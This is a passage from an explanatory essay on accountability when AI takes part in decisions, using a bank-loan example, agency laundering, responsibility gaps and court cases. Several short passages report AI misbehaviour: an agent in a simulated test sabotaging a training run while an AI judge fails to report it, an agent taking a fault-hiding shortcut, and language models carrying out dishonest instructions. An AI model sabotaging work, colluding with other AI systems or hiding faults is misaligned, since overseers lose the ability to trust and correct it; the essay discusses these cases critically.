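A bank officer who refuses the baker a loan face to face has to be honest without being cruel. She may notice that the baker is frightened, ask why, and learn about a debt to a violent relative. If the software refuses the loan and sends a letter, the officer never has to do any of this. She may still care about borrowers as much as ever, but become slower to notice when one is in trouble.

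Practice does not always improve people, though. An officer who turns down thirty people a week may get better at it, or she may stop noticing their distress to protect herself. Vallor's argument holds only if the work teaches something and people have enough time and support to learn from it. If a job mainly hardens people, handing it to a machine might preserve their moral skill.

Moral deskilling is a plausible concern, but almost nobody has measured it, so there is hardly any direct evidence for or against it. The studies of polyps, code and fractions used tasks with correct answers, whereas people disagree about the right answer to many moral questions. Parts of moral skill are easier to test, such as noticing relevant details. A bank could give officers files that mention, halfway down a page, that the applicant is caring for a dying parent, and count how many officers bring it up.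 It could then compare officers who have used automatic refusals for years with similar officers who have not. The study would need to run over a long period.

### When losing a skill is no loss

Most people can no longer grind grain, steer by the stars or use a table of logarithms, and few of them are worse off for it. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who gets worse at coding on her own may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with AI than she ever did without it. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort on spotting polyps may have more left for examining difficult parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the polyps she finds.

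This reasoning holds only while the tool is available. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that a cyberattack could suddenly leave doctors without it. A bank can let some skills go because the baker can wait until Thursday if the software fails, but a patient in an ambulance can't wait, so a hospital needs people who can work without the tool. A few specialists may be enough if they practise regularly and can arrive in time.

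Yao adds that practising a task may have taught people something else, even if the task is no longer necessary and the technique for doing it is not worth teaching. Working out monthly repayments by hand taught loan officers little beyond arithmetic, so little is lost if a bank drops it. But reading through a year of a bakery's accounts may be how a new officer learns what an ordinary bad month looks like, even though the work seems tedious and software does it in seconds. Without that knowledge, she would have no reason to ask about an unusual spring.

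## Who answers for a decision in which a machine took part

Suppose the officer does not ask about the unusual spring, and the bank refuses a baker who would have repaid. The officer can point to the score, the vendor can say that the bank chose the cut-off, and the bank's managers can say that an officer signed the letter. All of them are right, but none of them has explained the refusal to the baker.

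Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is any person or body that the actor has to answer to. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its own conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Other writers use "accountability" much more loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Bovens's narrow version is useful because it lets us check which element is missing. If the bank publishes its model's code, it is transparent, but nobody has to answer questions about this baker. If it sends a long explanation and ignores the reply, the missing element is a forum.

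Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it an actor is only volunteering information. They can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen can expose a failure but have to leave the penalty to others. One refusal can involve several of these relationships:

| Who answers | To whom | For what | What may follow |
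|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Her manager | How she read the file | A warning or more training |
| Bank | An ombudsman or court | The cut-off, the staffing and the refusal | An order to reconsider or pay |
| Vendor | The bank | How well the model predicts | Loss of the contract |

Accountability is different from causation, blame and legal liability. The roadworks helped to cause the refusal, but nobody can question them. A new manager may have to explain a predecessor's mistake without being to blame for it. Legal liability is a duty to pay or put something right, and an insurer can meet it without anyone explaining anything.

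Someone can be responsible for a harm in one sense but not in another. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, borrow an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks her ship. She had a duty to look after the ship and she caused the wreck, but she may not deserve blame if her drinking came from extreme clinical anxiety. Her employer pays for the damage she caused. If an autopilot had steered the ship onto the rocks, it would have caused the wreck, but it would make no sense to resent it.

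The baker may not care much about blame. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that people expect when a service fails: correction of the error, compensation, punishment, and steps to prevent another failure. The bank could correct the error by approving the loan, long before anyone settles who was at fault.

### "The system only advised"

The wording of an explanation can change who seems to have made a decision. A bank that refuses a baker a loan could describe the same refusal by writing that its system only advised, which makes the decision the signing officer's, or that the system decided, which seems to make it nobody's. It would be more useful to write, "We refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 10%, our model put yours at 12%, and none of us checked why your spring was bad." This tells the baker three things that people did or failed to do, and the baker can object to each.

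Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, points out that misleading wording can be innocent. Staff may describe a complicated program as if it were a person to help the applicant understand it. The applicant is then less likely to get the result changed, because the explanation directs them away from anyone who could change it.

Rubel and colleagues call the general problem agency laundering. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. She has the power to do so herself. Instead she appoints a committee of people who she knows will abolish it, and tells the teachers that the committee decided. Somebody launders their agency when all of these conditions hold:

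1. They are morally responsible for some area.
2. They give another person, a process or a machine a causal role in it.
3. They credit that person, process or machine with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how much they themselves caused.
5. They therefore fail to account properly for something they should answer for.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head leaves the question to a full committee because she believes in departmental democracy, she has to account only for setting up the committee, even if she knows how it will vote. But applying this condition requires already knowing what each person has to account for, and the parties often disagree about that.

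Rubel and colleagues apply the test to Uber, which used forecasts of high demand to bring drivers onto the road. The extra drivers could wipe out the higher fares that had attracted them. Uber's chief executive at the time said the market set these higher fares. But Uber had designed the payment system and sent the messages, so the market was a poor explanation for why a driver who had gone to Times Square on New Year's Eve found ordinary fares. The company's reminders that a driver was close to an earnings goal were not laundering, because Uber openly admitted using them to keep people driving.

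Their other example is the Houston school district, which used a private company's program to rate teachers by their pupils' test results and removed 20% to 25% of those it rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores. The district explained that correcting one score would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change every other teacher's score. A court agreed that this violated the teachers' right to due process. Rubel and colleagues also argue that the dismissed teachers were probably not ineffective. They cite evidence that such scores are imprecise and make rankings unstable. This shows that some dismissals were probably mistakes, but not that most were.

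### Blaming the nearest person

Organisations can also avoid answering for a decision by blaming a person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the technology protects it by taking the blame for something they had little control over.

In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no gauge that directly measured some of the important water levels. Because a tank they relied on stayed full, the operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline.

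Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But designers had built the control room, managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks, and regulators had neglected valve maintenance. The operators' mistakes were easier to see because they came last.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge the company. She bore some responsibility, since her job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed a job that required her to keep watching while almost nothing happened, and Bainbridge had warned 35 years before the crash that people cannot do this for long. Elish's cases show how blame can fall on one person, but they don't show how often this happens.

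A loan officer can be in the same position. If she has time to read only 40 of her 300 files, she can fairly be held responsible for those 40, but whoever assigned her all 300 should answer for the rest. Anyone who says the system only advised her is holding her responsible for all 300.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for relying on a final reviewer when people made the important choices at the start. He separates administrative errors, such as poor data or calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide how much fairness matters compared with efficiency. At the bank, an engineer might answer for a model that gave a figure of 12% when it should have given 6%. Only the board can answer for leaving out the £500 of harm to a good borrower, a choice it made before the baker applied.

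### The responsibility gap

So far there has always been somebody to find. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that with some machines there is nobody. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that someone should answer but no one fairly can. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what happens only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
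2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Some harms come from what such machines have learned.
4. So for some harms, neither the maker nor the operator is responsible.

With ordinary products, instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. A user who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no one expects candles to explode. A learning machine comes with no complete list of what it will do. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. The maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

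The argument applies to fewer systems than it may seem to. Many credit models do not learn between updates, so a bank can test the version it is using. Most AI agents also run on a model that stays fixed while they work. But what an agent does depends on the web pages and files it comes across, and nobody can test it on all of them. Matthias similarly writes that programmers hand over part of their control to the machine's surroundings.

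Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should answer when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. He argues against holding the designers responsible, because they meant the weapon to make its own choices. In a passage quoted by Danaher (2017) in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, he accepts that an army could insist on holding the commanding officer responsible, but commanders would then sometimes answer for actions they could not control. He also rules out the machine, because nobody can punish it. Since he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

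The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* directly challenges the claim about punishment. Most critics have instead re-examined the responsibility of the people involved.

### Answering for a risk

They usually reply that people can answer for a risk without foreseeing each harm. Suppose a bank finds in testing that a system wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, which would be about 200 of the 10,000 people who apply each year. The managers cannot know that the baker will be one of them, but they know roughly how many there will be, and they chose to use the system.

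Matthias anticipated this and rejected it in a footnote, because statistics about how lifts usually perform do not guarantee that a particular lift will work. That is true, but the managers do not need a guarantee to be answerable for accepting 200 wrong refusals. In another footnote, Matthias concedes most of the point by allowing that a lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, even if not for the particular half-hour when an executive was stuck in it on the 34th floor.

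Babushkina reaches a similar conclusion by looking at decisions instead of actions. In her example, someone is choosing whether to adopt an animal they cannot see, and an AI system estimates from a photograph how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but it learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background, so the person could end up adopting a wolf that was photographed on grass. Babushkina holds that using the system does not excuse the person, who is free to look for more information and should ask what reasons they have to believe the output. That seems fair if asking would have revealed the problem with the snow, but the developer bears more responsibility if only the developer could have found it.

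Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that responsibility for what autonomous weapons do lies within the military chain of command. Responsibility is easier to assign in an army because ranks already determine who may give which orders. A bank that rents an AI agent built on another firm's model has contracts with its supplier instead, and these may be written to pass responsibility to someone else.

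Two problems remain after these replies. First, some harms will surprise people who took every reasonable precaution. This also happens without AI, and Matthias himself notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, societies share the cost through taxes and insurance. Second, accepting a risk of harm is usually less serious than causing the harm on purpose. If a weapon massacres a village, a commander who accepted a small chance of a malfunction deserves some blame, but much less than one who ordered the killing. Survivors may feel that this blame does not match what happened to them, and further investigation will not find anyone who deserves the rest.

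Rubel and colleagues warn that the idea of a responsibility gap can itself be misused. If a toy company sells a robot without testing whether it can knock over a toddler, and then explains that machine learning is unpredictable, it is using the gap to obscure its own responsibility, which they call agency laundering.

### More than one gap

Philosophers have since divided the gap into four, which need different remedies. The examples and remedies here apply the division to lending and benefits.

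| Gap | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves the blame | A careful bank refuses the baker because of a fault that no test would have found | Compensation without fault |
| Moral accountability: people cannot explain what they did to those affected | The officer doesn't understand the score she relied on | Training, or a simpler model |
| Public accountability: officials cannot explain a decision to the public | A benefits office cannot tell a court why its system stopped a payment | Records, and contracts that give the office access to them |
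| Active responsibility: people do not see preventing harm as their job | Engineers assume that the bank will check for unfair refusals, and the bank assumes that they did | Duties assigned before the system goes live |

Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability. The baker's immediate problem is closer to the kind in the second row, and the bank could solve it even if no one deserves blame.

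Danaher later argued that people should welcome some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he considers choices in which every option does serious wrong to somebody, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator. People who make such choices may carry guilt for years, and others may blame them. Handing the choice to a machine could spare them some of that guilt and blame.

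Susienka would object that the patients are owed this burden. Even if Danaher is right about guilt, his argument supports a gap in blame, not in accountability. The hospital would still have to explain to the dead patient's family how it set priorities and why it had only one ventilator. There is also a danger that managers will call a shortage a tragedy when they could have avoided it by buying more equipment.

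### Contributions that nobody can separate

All these arguments depend on our being able to work out who did what. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that joint work with AI often makes this impossible. The finished text looks the same whether a person wrote every sentence of a report after an AI system suggested its main idea, or an AI system wrote every sentence of a plan the person had already formed. Ye is concerned about "unowned judgment", a conclusion that affects other people but that no one is prepared to defend.

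His main example is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. In 2026, ICML, a major machine-learning conference, barred some reviewers from using language models. It hid instructions in papers to catch those who did, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. Ye points out that detecting AI use does not show whether a reviewer understood the criticisms in the review. A reviewer who let a model fix the grammar might be able to defend every point, while another might be unable to explain an objection that led to a paper's rejection.

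People who are asked to disclose their use of AI may have reason to hide it. Ye describes interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. If people lose credit for disclosing it, records of who contributed what will be incomplete where they are needed.

But accountability doesn't require separating the contributions. Two co-authors can both answer for a false claim in their book, even if neither remembers who wrote the sentence. Accountability depends on whether somebody took on the duty to check the claim. Ye's argument is stronger against systems that try to divide blame in proportion to each party's contribution.

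### Sanctions that do not reach the agent

If the human and machine contributions to a decision are hard to separate, it might seem natural to make the AI agent answerable too. Cranefield and Oren want to design software agents that can take part in accountability by giving accounts of what they did, demanding accounts from others and changing their behaviour afterwards. An agent might also plan differently if it expected someone to question it.

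An AI agent seems able to meet several of Bovens's elements of accountability. It can already report its actions and answer questions about them, though its answers may not match what produced its behaviour. Making it face consequences is harder, because it has no career to lose. DeBardeleben adds that predicting consequences is different from bearing them. The agent assigned to rescue a failing simulation might take a shortcut even though it predicts that doing so will hide a fault. Engineers can retrain the agent afterwards, but that alters a product and does not make the agent bear the consequences.

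DeBardeleben thinks giving AI agents something to lose might make matters worse, because a system that cared about keeping its position would have a reason to hide its mistakes or resist being switched off. He would rather divide the work so that the process that proposes an action is never the only one to approve and audit it. Separate review can still fail. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work did not report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

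### What people ask machines to do

Delegating can also change how the person behaves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues describe 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll they had seen, and higher reports earned more money. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others chose how to instruct a machine to report for them.

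| How the roll was reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% |
| By a machine, following rules the participant set for each roll | About 75% |
| By a machine trained on data the participant chose | About half |
| By a machine given a goal, from most accuracy to most profit | 12% to 16% |

Participants who cheated by setting rules had to specify that a two should become a six, while those who set a goal only had to favour profit and the machine would lie for them. The pattern held whether or not people had a choice about delegating, so it does not simply reflect dishonest people choosing to use machines. Some participants may have taken the profit setting as a sign that the researchers approved of it, in which case the result partly reflects the design of the controls, though real software offers managers similar ones.

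The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. People did not always ask the machine to cheat more than they asked the human, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did. Explicit warnings against cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

A bank manager who tells an agent to cut defaults by a fifth, without saying how, is in much the same position as the participants who set a goal in the dice experiment, although rolling dice for small sums is very different from running a bank. If the agent meets the target by refusing loans to everyone from a poor district, the manager can truthfully say that nobody ordered that. An investigator would need to see the instruction as well as the refusals, and to ask what the manager expected the instruction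 to lead to.

### How courts assign the decision

Courts have found it easier than philosophers to identify who is responsible, because they ask who owed a duty to the person harmed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website stated that the airline did not give refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

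Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, described this as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the passenger did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

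The tribunal did not have to settle whether the chatbot had decided anything or whether anyone could have predicted its answer. Its ruling does not bind other courts, and the case was easy in one respect because the airline had put its own chatbot on its own website.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, the defendant is a vendor of hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software's screening discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

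Workday argued that it was not Mobley's employer. American discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could count as one, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. A company that sells spreadsheets does not take on that job, even if an employer uses one to sort applicants. In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley's age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

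Like the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the agency theory extends responsibility to the firm whose software made the assessment. The employer may also be liable, since a person who acts through an agent usually remains liable. This matters for applicants, who may not know whether the vendor or the employer set the rule that excluded them.

### A named owner

An organisation can avoid much of this argument by settling beforehand who will answer for a decision. Ye proposes checkpoints at which a named person must be able to explain a judgement, endorse it, respond to challenges and correct it. For the bank's small loans, that person might be the head of lending, with the power to stop the system the same day without asking the sales department.

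Without that power, a named owner merely takes the blame when the system fails. The owner also needs time and information, and must be able to change the cut-off as well as reverse individual refusals. Even then, one person may not understand a system that several firms built, and a large bank may have hundreds of systems. Naming an owner gives the baker somebody to ask, but the answer may still be poor.

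### Reasons that somebody else can test

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, tries to improve the answer. He proposes that every important choice in a delegation should carry a statement of what would have changed it, in a form that a third party can test. A record would contain the options, the recommendation, the reason for it, the level of confidence and this reversal condition. For the baker, it might read:

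- **Options:** lend £20,000, lend £10,000, or refuse.
- **Recommendation:** refuse.
- **Reason:** takings fell by 30% last spring, with no explanation.
- **Confidence:** medium, because there are only two years of accounts.
- **What would change it:** evidence that the cause was temporary.

Somebody who took no part in the decision reads only this record and predicts how changes to the file would affect the outcome. They should predict that adding a letter from the council about roadworks would lead to a loan, and that changing the bakery's name would make no difference. The bank then runs the same model on the original file and on each altered version, without showing it the record. If the letter has no effect, the stated reason may not have been the real one. If the name has an effect, something the record leaves out is influencing the decision.

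A wrong prediction is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove deceit, because the model may behave inconsistently or the second run may lack information the first had. Lumbroso has not yet carried out the test, and his own experience suggests people will find the records hard to write. When he audited ten reversal conditions written in real use, all ten described the consequences of being wrong instead of what would change the decision.

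He illustrates the need for such records with the Virginia judges. They had to write down reasons only for sentences outside the guidelines, and they could follow or ignore the recommendation while staying within them. Black defendants' sentences were 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. Researchers could find this pattern across thousands of cases, but nobody could look up why a particular judge had ignored the recommendation.

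Lumbroso acknowledges that written reasons might not have reduced the disparity. People can invent respectable reasons afterwards, and nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one fact changed. Rubel and colleagues face the same problem. They praise Wisconsin's Supreme Court for requiring judges to support a risk score with independent factors, but admit that a judge might just find factors to match the score.

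A reason can also pass the test and be a bad one. If the bank records that it would have lent to the same baker in a richer district, the test can confirm that this is true, but somebody still has to decide that a rule based on the district's wealth is unacceptable.

### Liability that follows control

The remaining remedy is to make each party pay for the harms it was best placed to prevent. The vendor would pay for harm caused by defects it hid or failed to test for, and the bank for harm caused by its cut-off, staffing or choice of system. The officer would be liable only if she had been careless with a file she had time to read.

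Suppose the bank's 200 wrong refusals each do £500 of harm, and an extra check costing £60,000 a year would prevent 150 of them. The check would avoid £75,000 of harm. The bank would buy it if it had to pay for all the harm, but not if it paid for none. DeBardeleben stresses that liability improves a decision only if the organisation turns it into controls like this before anything goes wrong, and that otherwise it arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact".

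Control over a decision is often hard to divide between the parties. If the vendor's model slightly overestimates the risk of lending to bakeries and the bank's cut-off is slightly too strict, either error might have been harmless alone. A court could make both firms liable for the whole amount and leave them to share it, which would protect the baker but lead to a second dispute between the firms.

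Liability also depends on people complaining. If only one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants complains, the check saves the bank £7,500 in claims but costs £60,000, so the bank has no financial reason to buy it. A regulator could make up the difference with fines or its own inspections. People like Rafqa, the engineer who never saw the job advert, would gain little from private claims because they have no refusal to complain about.
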